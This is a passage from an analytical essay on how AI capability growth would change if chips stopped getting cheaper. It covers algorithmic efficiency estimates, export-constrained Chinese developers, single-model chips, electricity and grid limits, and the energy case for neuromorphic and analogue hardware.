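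Their scale also allows a rough estimate of how much a stall would slow progress. Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With compute held constant, they would have gained about 0.3 points, though estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5. By the same formula, a 1.4-fold improvement in chips adds about 0.06 points. If spending kept growing, a stall would therefore remove about a tenth of yearly progress at first.

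Estimates are much higher for how fast others catch up with the leading models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels. These figures include gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, which the 2024 study mostly left out.

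Catching up is easier than leading because developers who are behind can copy methods that already work and train on a better model's answers. A reader of the full post on LessWrong added that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, which makes them look more efficient than they are. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the rate of efficiency gains at the frontier would matter more than the rate of catching up, because the leading developers would have nobody to copy.

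Estimates of efficiency gains also depend heavily on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that an earlier estimate for image recognition could change about tenfold with the target chosen. An old network needs only a little more compute than a new one to reach an easy target but might need far more to reach a hard one, so the new method appears to save more as the target rises.

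Ho seems to think progress is slower when measured by loss alone. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* quotes his informal guess that this progress had recently been somewhat below threefold a year, with post-training raising the total.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 study implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind this gain. They took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps less than doubled the compute needed.

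They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the standard network for language before transformers. All the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Even after adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total was under 100.

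Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at several sizes, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Correcting a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data adds another factor of 3.7. The old rule wasted little compute in small models but more as models grew. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain.

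This makes the estimate of threefold a year a poor guide to what would happen if computing stopped getting cheaper. If researchers invented nothing after the mixture-of-experts transformer and developers simply trained larger versions of it, algorithms would still appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. That apparent progress would also stop if chips stopped improving and spending stopped growing.

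The exact figures are uncertain. The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold advantage is a very long extrapolation, and LSTMs might scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also found that changes in scaling exponents had contributed very little. But that study relied on published models, in which better algorithms and bigger budgets tended to appear together, so it could easily have missed the effect, and it did not have enough data to test for it.

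*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past efficiency gains favoured large scale, but suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at scale because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects ten times the compute next year has good reason to look for methods that work well at that scale. With a fixed amount of compute, it would look for methods that suit the machines it has, and might find more of them than the historical record suggests.

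The same work gives an extreme example of what happens if it doesn't. Suppose

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 changes nothing until compute grows as well. Real progress is presumably somewhere between this and a world in which better algorithms help equally at every scale.

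### Evidence from small models

The cost of training a small model to a fixed quality is a useful check on efficiency gains, because gains that depend on ever more compute can't lower it much. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. In 2026, Karpathy's nanochat, a small program for training language models, produced a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less.

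*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, suggests how the gain might divide up:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

The post's author says they have no experience training language models, and the split is a guess, though the total is more reliable. Without the factor for hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Without better data as well, it would be about 1.4-fold a year.

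If efficiency improved 1.9-fold a year, the general method in the crossover example would still overtake the engineered system fairly quickly, after 4.4 years on a fixed budget, compared with 2.6 years at threefold. But nanochat benefited from hindsight, as the modernised 1989 digit recogniser did, so even 1.9-fold may be too high for a world in which compute had never grown.

Compute limits the search for new methods as well as their use. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention useful mainly at large scale can look ordinary in a small test. The mistaken rule for dividing compute went uncorrected until 2022 partly because finding the error took many large training runs.

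If a laboratory already had a huge cluster when chips stopped improving, the methods it failed to find would mostly be ones that need even more compute, which it could not have used anyway. The bigger difficulty would be that every large test takes time away from training the next model.

Falling prices for finished models may overstate how far efficiency gains could replace better chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that remaining decline to distillation from ever better large models. Those large models would improve more slowly if computing stopped getting cheaper.

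### Gains that developers can take only once

Some efficiency gains, such as using chips more fully and storing numbers in fewer bits, have a fixed limit. The table gives rough estimates of how much gain remains for training. The end points are guesses, and the starting point is the low use of current chips that Fu described.

| Source of gain | Now | Possible end point | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
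| Share of peak speed used | 20% | 40–60% | 2–3× |
| Length of numbers | 8 bits | 4 bits | 1.5–2× |
| Best length of a training run | 9 months | 11–19 months | 1.3–2.2× |

The last row follows from Epoch AI's model of training runs. If chips stopped improving and algorithms improved only 1.9-fold a year, the best length for a training run would rise to 1 ÷ ln(1.9) years, or about 19 months.

Together, the three gains multiply to between 4-fold and 13-fold, which would replace four to eight years of chip progress at 1.4-fold a year. The upper figure is optimistic because the gains interfere with one another. For example, shorter numbers speed up arithmetic more than memory, so a larger share of the arithmetic circuits may sit idle until data arrives.

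A stall would make some of this work more valuable, because engineers could keep improving programs for the same chips instead of starting again with each generation. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that Intel, while still waiting for its next server AI chip, improved its results by up to 36% between two rounds of a standard speed test, probably because of better software.

Developers would also have more reason to work on efficiency. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that scarce computing will push companies towards more efficient ways of serving their models. A company with plenty of cheap chips can often gain more by having its engineers work on something else.

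### Why capacity for agents grew faster than compute

Efficiency can also come from chips that suit the work better. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares the 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity for running agents with the 2.6-fold growth in its peak computing power. Much of both increases came from adding chips. They differ by a factor of about 1.8, which is the growth in capacity that peak speed does not measure.

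An agent working on a long task keeps a record of everything it has read, which the chip has to store and fetch repeatedly. Epoch AI's index of computing capacity for agents therefore depends on memory size, memory speed and the links between chips, as well as arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips had half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of the world's capacity for agents. The index leaves out improvements in software, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress.

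A stall in operations per dollar would still leave some room for gains from better-balanced chips. For each unit of peak speed, Blackwell chips have 0.73 ÷ 0.50 = 1.46 times the average capacity. If every chip in the world were as well balanced, capacity would rise by an estimated 46% without any increase in peak speed.

That is about one year of chip progress at the old rate, although future designs could improve the balance further. The growth may already be slowing, since chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity for agents grew by a larger factor.

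### Chinese developers under export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have had to compete with fewer and weaker chips. Their progress is a partial test of whether efficiency can make up for limited hardware.

DeepSeek is the best-known case of efficiency gains making up for weaker chips. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a 671-billion-parameter model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 was an H100 with much slower links between chips, made to comply with the US export rules of the time. DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design that activates only 37 billion parameters for each token, did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and compressed the record of earlier text that attention keeps in memory. It also set aside part of each processor to manage traffic over the slow links. The final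 training run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research.

When DeepSeek's chips were limited, it used efficiency engineering to build a general learner that was cheaper to train. Even so, Together AI lists DeepSeek-V3 among the training runs that used only about 20% of their chips' peak speed. DeepSeek had a strong reason to use its chips well, so the 60% in the table above may be very hard to achieve.

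By 2026 the gap between Chinese models and the leading models was small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts open models, which anyone can download, four months behind in May. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable if imperfect guide to how far Chinese models lagged. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

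Chinese developers trail American ones by less than the difference in computing would suggest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven. If leading developers' compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a country with one-seventh of the compute should be about nine months behind. National totals are a crude measure, since companies also use this computing to serve customers, but Chinese developers still seem to get more out of their chips than expected.

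Chinese companies may also have had more chips than the official figures show. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $3 billion would buy about 75,000 H100s, over 35 times as many chips as DeepSeek reported using for V3. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

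Learning from rivals is probably a bigger problem for the comparison. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of its models. Even without training on a leading model's outputs, developers can learn a lot from it, because they can see from its success which methods are worth trying. If computing stopped getting cheaper everywhere, no richer country would be developing more advanced models for others to learn from.

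Chinese developers' compute also kept growing, even though the export controls made chips scarcer. The case is good evidence that efficient general methods can make up for having several times less compute than a rival. It provides much less evidence about whether such methods could keep improving for decades on a fixed amount of compute.

### Chips built for one model

A more drastic way to save compute is to build a chip that runs only one model. The Canadian start-up Taalas announced one, the HC1, in February 2026. Its circuits hold the fixed parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, so it doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory chips. Taalas claims the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, far more than a GPU can.

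The drawback is that models go out of date. Llama 3.1 was already a year and a half old when Taalas announced the chip. Suppose such a chip costs $60 million to design, takes six months to make, and saves $5 million a month compared with running the model on GPUs. If a better model replaces this one after a year, the chip is in use for six months and the company loses $30 million. If the model stays in use for three years, the chip saves $150 million over the remaining 30 months and the company gains $90 million.

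A stall in chip progress would strengthen the case for a chip built to run a single model. Models would probably improve more slowly, so each would stay in use longer, and competing GPUs would stop getting cheaper, at least through better technology. A chip that runs any transformer is a safer investment because it still works when a new model replaces the old one, but it can't save as much.

These savings have a drawback. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even when other ideas might be better. Neural networks did badly for decades on ordinary processors and succeeded once researchers could use GPUs, which happened to be good at the arithmetic they required. Capsule networks, a later alternative for recognising images, needed operations that the chips of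 the time handled poorly, so they were hard to test at a useful size.

While general-purpose chips improved quickly, companies had little reason to build specialised ones, because general-purpose chips could soon overtake them, as they had overtaken Lisp machines. Hooker thinks the end of this era makes it more expensive to try unusual ideas. A company that has spent billions on chips designed for transformers will want to keep using transformers, and a new kind of network would have to beat them on those same chips.

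Transformers have benefited from being well suited to GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers produced 72% of the efficiency gain they measured, on a logarithmic scale. If the largest gains come from rare changes like this one, chips that make such changes harder could slow progress overall.

A stall might also give new ideas more time, however, because a chip designed for an unusual kind of network would no longer fall behind GPUs while its designers were working on it. But somebody would have to pay for that chip before anyone knew how well the network worked at scale, and in a stall most of the money would probably go to transformers, which already have customers.

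## Energy per operation and brain-like hardware

The main attraction of neuromorphic chips, which engineers model on the brain, is low energy use, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If chips' performance per dollar stopped improving, the value of saving energy would depend on whether developers were short of money for electricity or of electricity itself.

### What electricity costs

An accelerator (a chip for AI work, such as a GPU) that draws 1 kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $613 at 7 cents each. The figures in the table are based on a price of $40,000 for the accelerator and its share of the server, and exclude interest, repairs and cooling.

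| Years in use | Hardware cost per year | Electricity per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10,000 | $613 | 6% |
| 8 | $5,000 | $613 | 11% |
| 15 | $2,667 | $613 | 19% |

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made a similar calculation for the H100 in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Five years of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price.

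A stall would raise electricity's share of the total cost because operators would keep their chips longer. Cheaper hardware would raise it further. If competition and longer-lived factories cut the accelerator's price by a factor of 3.7, as in the earlier example, electricity would make up 31% of the total cost over eight years.

Even large increases in electricity prices would do little to stop AI developers at present. The energy economist Severin Borenstein estimates that concentrated demand has added 2 to 3 cents to the retail price of a kilowatt-hour in PJM, the power market covering the American mid-Atlantic, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). Three cents would add $263 a year to the cost of running the accelerator, or about 2.5% of its total yearly cost over a four-year life.

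In the long run, though, the price of electricity limits how cheap computing can get. A free accelerator would still cost $613 a year to run. If energy efficiency stopped improving, computing would eventually stop getting cheaper even if manufacturing costs kept falling.

### Why grid connections can bind when the price does not

According to Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the grid equipment it needs takes five to 15. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the United States has enough electricity but can't connect new sites quickly. Before connecting a data centre or power plant, grid operators must study how it would change the flow of power and whether the grid needs upgrades. The median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to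 55 months in 2023.

Companies would pay to skip this wait. A $40,000 accelerator with a four-year life loses $10,000 in value, about 16 times its yearly electricity bill, if it sits idle for a year. Its owner would do better to pay ten times the normal price for power than to wait that long. But many grid operators handle requests in order of arrival, so a higher bid doesn't help much. pv magazine USA's *Interconnection queues cut across new renewable and fossil source timelines* (2026) reports that some utilities have begun to favour projects that can supply reliable power soon.

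The queues exaggerate demand. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that data centres had asked the Dallas utility Oncor for 293 gigawatts by the end of September, almost nine times the most its system had ever carried. Borenstein says that developers routinely file the same project with several utilities and build wherever they can get power first. He recalls that forecasts in the late 1990s badly overestimated the internet's electricity use, because computing became much more efficient. Even so, he thinks utilities lack the equipment to meet the demand expected in the next few years.

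At a site with a fixed power supply,

operations per second = watts × operations per joule.

Once a site is using all the power it can get, cheaper chips add no computing unless they are also more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of machine-learning chips doubles every three years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in computing from the same power supply would take about 30 years. A developer short of power would be in much the same position as if computing had stopped getting cheaper, even if chip prices kept falling.

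For data centres, energy is mostly a limit on how fast computing can grow. Works in Progress cites a projection that AI computing would need 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 if it kept growing as it did in 2025. That is roughly 3% of the world's average electricity use. Utilities could supply it eventually, but perhaps not as soon as developers want. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, says that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even well-funded projects.

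### The energy of one operation

Ho and colleagues supply the table's figures for the H100 and for moving data. The B200 figure assumes the chip draws 1 kilowatt and does 16-bit arithmetic at half the 8-bit speed listed in Dally's slides.

| Event | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 0.7 |
| One 16-bit operation on a B200 | 0.4 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
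| Fetching one bit from DRAM | 5 |
| Fetching one 16-bit number from DRAM | 80 |
| One signal crossing a synapse in the brain | 0.002 to 2 |
| Erasing one bit at the theoretical minimum | 0.000000003 |

The range for the brain is wide because nobody knows how many operations it performs. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and an average neuron may fire anywhere from once every ten seconds to ten times a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ signals a second. Dividing 20 watts by these figures gives the range in the table. If each signal counts as one operation, the brain could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a B200 to 200 times more efficient. But a signal might be equivalent to many operations, or to much less than one.

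Memory is a clearer weakness of conventional chips. When a model generates text for one user on a B200, fetching each 16-bit parameter from memory takes 80 picojoules, while the two operations that use it take 0.8. If 100 users share the fetch, it takes 0.8 picojoules per user. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds that moving data can use more energy than arithmetic in many modern workloads. A data centre can reduce this problem by grouping its users, but a robot or a hearing aid can't, because it has only one user.

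This also shows how far Oak Lab is from its goal of running a trillion parameters on 20 watts. Fetching a trillion 8-bit parameters from DRAM takes 40 joules. If the agent used all of them for every step, it could take one step every two seconds, with no energy left for arithmetic.

### How much room conventional chips have left

The theoretical minimum in the table is the Landauer limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release at least

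k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the ln 2, but their other uncertainties are far larger.) A 16-bit operation on a B200 uses over 100 million times as much. That comparison makes the remaining room look much larger than it is, because one operation involves many bits and a transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold a bit reliably.

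Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a more practical limit for conventional digital chips. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

The estimate uses a plausible range for each quantity. For example, an ideal chip might switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for one 4-bit operation and run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut the energy used in the wires twelvefold. Some studies find that below about 0.2 volts, extra leakage cancels the gain.

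Sampling from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. The B200 already achieves part of this gain, and the central estimate is about 115 times its efficiency.

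If efficiency doubled every three years, a 200-fold improvement on the H100 would take 23 years, until about 2045. The limit could arrive much sooner in practice, since it assumes that engineers get close to the best design physics allows. It also wouldn't apply to every kind of chip, because Ho and colleagues excluded analogue arithmetic, computing inside memory, and reversible circuits, which recover some of the energy that would otherwise become heat. Neuromorphic designs rely on the first two.

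### How neuromorphic chips save energy

Most neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks. A spiking neuron adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by a learned weight. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief signal, or spike, and lowers its total. A neuron that receives no signals does almost no computation.

A spiking neuron with 4,096 inputs, each of which spikes in 5% of time steps, performs about 820 additions over four steps. A conventional neuron with the same number of inputs performs 4,096 multiplications, each followed by an addition. *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (2026) uses the common estimates of 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 for a multiplication with an addition, both for 32-bit numbers on an old manufacturing process. By these estimates, the spiking neuron uses 26 times less energy. But the calculation includes only arithmetic, and a conventional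 network would also use much less energy with 4-bit numbers.

Neuromorphic chips also keep memory beside the circuits that use it, as *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) explains. This avoids the 80 picojoules needed to fetch a number from DRAM, but on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model needs many chips.

Some designs do the arithmetic in analogue form with memristors, components whose electrical resistance stores a weight. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage divided by the resistance, which amounts to multiplying the input by the weight. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so a grid of memristors can calculate thousands of weighted sums at once without moving the weights.

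The savings could be large, but the evidence is still weak. *Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (2026) reports 12.7 times lower energy use than a digital version, but that figure compares a simulation of one design with an estimate for the other. *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026) includes a physical memristor experiment, but its energy comparison leaves out the energy used to convert between analogue and digital signals and to deliver the data. These could easily use up much of the saving.

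### Comparisons that count data movement

A spiking neuron that runs for 15 steps can send 0 to 15 spikes, giving 16 possible levels. A conventional neuron can express the same 16 levels with one 4-bit number, sent once. In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) matched pairs of networks in this way and calculated the energy of each, including the energy used to move data. The table gives some results from a later revision of the paper.

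| Network and test | Time steps | Accuracy, conventional | Accuracy, spiking | Spiking energy ÷ conventional energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 7 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 2.24 |
| RepVGG, ImageNet | 10 | 78.3% | 78.2% | 2.23 |
| Transformer, film reviews (SST-2) | 3 | 90.1% | 89.9% | 1.50 |
| Transformer, film reviews (SST-2) | 15 | 91.7% | 91.6% | 3.76 |

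The spiking networks use about as much energy as conventional ones when they run for only a few steps, but this reduces their accuracy. With five steps, a spiking network uses less energy only if fewer than about 5.7% of its neurons spike at each step. At 15 steps, a spiking version of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, needed 3.8 times as much energy as the conventional version.

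The main problem is the energy needed to move spikes. Each spike travels with its own routing information, which Yan and colleagues estimate takes 3 picojoules per bit, based on Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi, compared with 0.25 for sending ordinary numbers in a steady stream. When they assumed the two figures were equal, the spiking version of VGG16 used 59 to 87% as much energy as the conventional version across all 12 cases. At the Loihi figure, it used less energy in only one. The disadvantage is therefore partly a matter of engineering, and better chips could remove it. These are calculations rather than measurements, but they leave out the energy of controlling the chip, which probably favours the spiking side.

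Other work also casts doubt on the energy advantage of spiking networks. *STEP* (2025) finds that spiking transformers use slightly less energy for arithmetic than transformers with low-precision numbers, but more once memory access is included. *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) found that a conventional convolution used 1.84 times as much energy as one time step of a spiking one, so the spiking version uses more energy if it needs two or more time steps. Even *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026), which presents a spiking language model, states that its spike counts don't establish an energy advantage for the whole system.

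Spiking networks look more promising for sensors. *A modality-aware benchmark reveals when spiking neural networks benefit edge sensing* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with conventional networks on 24 datasets and seven ordinary devices, including phones and a Raspberry Pi. Networks with the same basic design had similar accuracy on most tasks. The spiking networks used less energy, by a factor of as little as 1.27 for images and up to 29.58 for event sensors, which report only changes. They also took about three times as long on the event-sensor tasks. Together, these figures imply that a device drew about a ninetieth of the power, which is hard to believe of a phone, so the energy figures may partly reflect counted operations rather than measured energy. Du and colleagues only simulated the neuromorphic chips.

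### Measurements on neuromorphic chips

The energy savings measured on actual neuromorphic chips depend heavily on how much work the conventional chip is doing. *Exploratory Movement Strategies for Texture Discrimination with a Neuromorphic Tactile Sensor* (2025) reports that a neuromorphic chip drew 6.53 milliwatts while recognising textures by touch, whereas a GPU drew 16.31 watts, about 2,500 times as much. But the GPU drew 15.95 watts even when idle. Subtracting idle power from both chips reduces the ratio to about 88. A large GPU is poorly suited to such a small task, though a battery-powered robot hand would still benefit from the difference.

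*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) compares Intel's Loihi 2 with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer, at removing noise from speech. Loihi 2 used 32 times less energy when both processed one time step at a time, but only 3.3 times less when the Jetson processed ten steps together. With batches of 256 recordings, the Jetson appears to have used less energy than Loihi 2. The Jetson also used 32-bit arithmetic while Loihi 2 used 8- and 16-bit numbers, so a better-tuned Jetson program might have reduced Loihi 2's advantage further.

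*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for large models. The test used a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2. The model's weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, so the chip can add instead of multiply. The table gives the energy per token in millijoules for one user. The Jetson ran Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer with 500 million parameters.

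| Task | Loihi 2 | Jetson, Qwen2.5 | H100, same model as Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, 500 tokens | 405 | 791 | 10,100 |
| Writing, 16,000 tokens | 405 | 1,200 | 9,800 |
| Reading, 500 tokens | 3.7 | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Reading, 16,000 tokens | 3.7 | 5.3 | 0.9 |

Loihi 2 compares well with the H100 when writing text for a single user, because the H100 then uses most of its energy while waiting for data from memory. The H100 does far better than Loihi 2 when it can read many tokens together, and serving many users would help it in the same way. The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from an early version of the program, and Intel, which makes the chip, has an interest in how they look. The Loihi 2 model also scored lower on a set of language tests, averaging about 40% against 51% for Qwen2.5. Much of that difference probably comes from training, since an ordinary transformer of the same size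 scored 41%.

Short tasks can also hide a large fixed energy overhead. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), moving data on and off the neuromorphic chip SpiNNaker2 took 10 to 100 times more energy than moving it on and off an ordinary processor or GPU. The developers expect the chip to use less energy than the others in continuous use, which seems plausible for a sensor that runs all day.

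In fair comparisons, neuromorphic chips therefore have roughly a two- to threefold advantage on small, continuous, single-user tasks, and a larger one where signals are very sparse. Current evidence suggests they have no advantage for large models serving many people.

### The argument that power limits favour brain-like designs

The case for expecting these chips to take over goes roughly like this:

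1. The electricity available for computing is limited.
2. Conventional chips will stop getting more efficient.
3. The brain does far more useful work per joule than conventional chips.
4. The brain's efficiency comes from features that engineers can copy, such as sparse signals and local memory.
5. Brain-like chips will therefore do the most useful work once conventional ones stop improving.

It is reasonable to assume that electricity is limited for small devices, but for data centres the limit is temporary. Conventional chips will probably stop getting more efficient, but perhaps not for 20 years. It is unclear whether the brain's advantage comes from using less energy per operation or from making better use of each one. People can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, which suggests that the brain makes good use of each operation. If the advantage comes mainly from how the brain learns,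 a better algorithm on a GPU could capture much of it.

The claim that engineers can copy the brain's efficiency is the weakest. They have copied its sparse signals and local memory, but the gains so far are modest. Conventional chips can use the same features without spikes, by skipping zeros, using shorter numbers or storing a model's parameters in the circuits, as the HC1 does.

Programming is another obstacle. Each Loihi 2 neuron can use only its own stored state, so Abreu and colleagues had to add special neurons to sum the squares across a layer, a trivial step on a GPU. They also had to replace two standard functions with approximations. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) suggests running spiking networks on general-purpose processors with a small addition for irregular data. Researchers could then change their networks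 without needing a new chip each time, but they would lose some of the energy savings of a specialised design.

Training is harder still, because backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would change the error, and a small change usually doesn't affect whether a neuron spikes. Researchers therefore have to treat the spiking threshold as smooth during training. They usually train on GPUs, as Du and colleagues did when they trained their spiking networks on Nvidia cards. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) applies Hooker's hardware lottery to this problem, arguing that backpropagation suits chips that multiply large tables of numbers in step, while brain-like learning rules use those chips poorly. As long as developers train on GPUs, neuromorphic chips can save energy only when the finished model runs.

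Manufacturing scale also favours conventional designs. In the earlier example, a $1 billion design added $500 to the cost of each chip, but it would add $50,000 if the company sold only 20,000 chips. Large models would also need many chips. Abreu and colleagues used a 32-chip system for a model with 370 million parameters. If that model filled the system, a trillion-parameter model would need about 86,000 such chips. Memristors are further from mass production, since most are still laboratory prototypes.

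A stall would give neuromorphic designers more time to catch up with GPUs, but they would need more than one gain in efficiency. A threefold gain equals about five years of progress at the recent rate. Aimone (2017) raised this problem in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* and argued that discoveries about the brain could keep supplying new algorithms after materials stopped improving. However, he had no measure of progress comparable to transistor counts, and he conceded that brain-like designs were unlikely to be fundamentally more powerful on general tasks.

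### Hinton's proposal for learning tied to one machine

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed a more radical way to save energy. In a lecture that CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises, he pointed out that digital computers use a lot of energy, and need very precise manufacturing, so that the same program runs identically on every machine. A computer that learns what to do may not need to behave identically to others. It could use cheap, low-power analogue parts that all differ slightly, and learn to make use of those differences.

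Backpropagation doesn't suit such a machine because it needs an accurate description of what each part does. Hinton wanted a learning method that works without one, and his forward-forward algorithm is a candidate. Each layer of the network learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data, using only measurements made at that layer, so no error signal has to travel backwards. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) adapts the idea to neurons that are either on or off, which replaces multiplications with looking up and adding weights. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) raises the possibility of networks with trillions of connections running on a few watts, though nobody has built anything close to that.

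The drawback is that the learned weights work only on the machine that learned them. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. A developer can copy a digital model onto 100,000 chips in minutes, but each of Hinton's machines would have to learn separately, perhaps by imitating another. At 1,000 tokens a second, a machine would take over three years to work through 100 billion tokens.

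Longer-lived hardware would make this less wasteful, since a machine that learned for three years could then work for ten or more. Unlike digital models, though, such machines still couldn't run as thousands of identical copies that learn from different data and combine the results. Hinton himself came to think that this matters more than energy. According to the magazine Noema, he now expects digital computation to prevail because copies of one model can run on many machines. Developers have also chosen digital computation, which is understandable when electricity is about 6% of the cost of an accelerator.

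### What success would mean for built-in knowledge

Neuromorphic chips would mostly give general learning methods another kind of hardware to run on. Abreu and colleagues ran a language model trained on text in the usual way, and Hinton's proposal depends on learning even more than current AI does. Neither design requires an expert to write rules for a task.

Du and colleagues found a small exception in recognising people's movements from radio signals, where spiking networks clearly beat conventional ones, with 81.4% accuracy against 71.7% on one dataset. A spiking neuron smooths out rapid changes in its input, and in these signals the rapid changes are mostly noise. The smoothing is a useful built-in assumption about the data, much like convolution for images, but it helped far less with other sensors. Adding a simple input filter to a conventional network might give it some of the same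 advantage.

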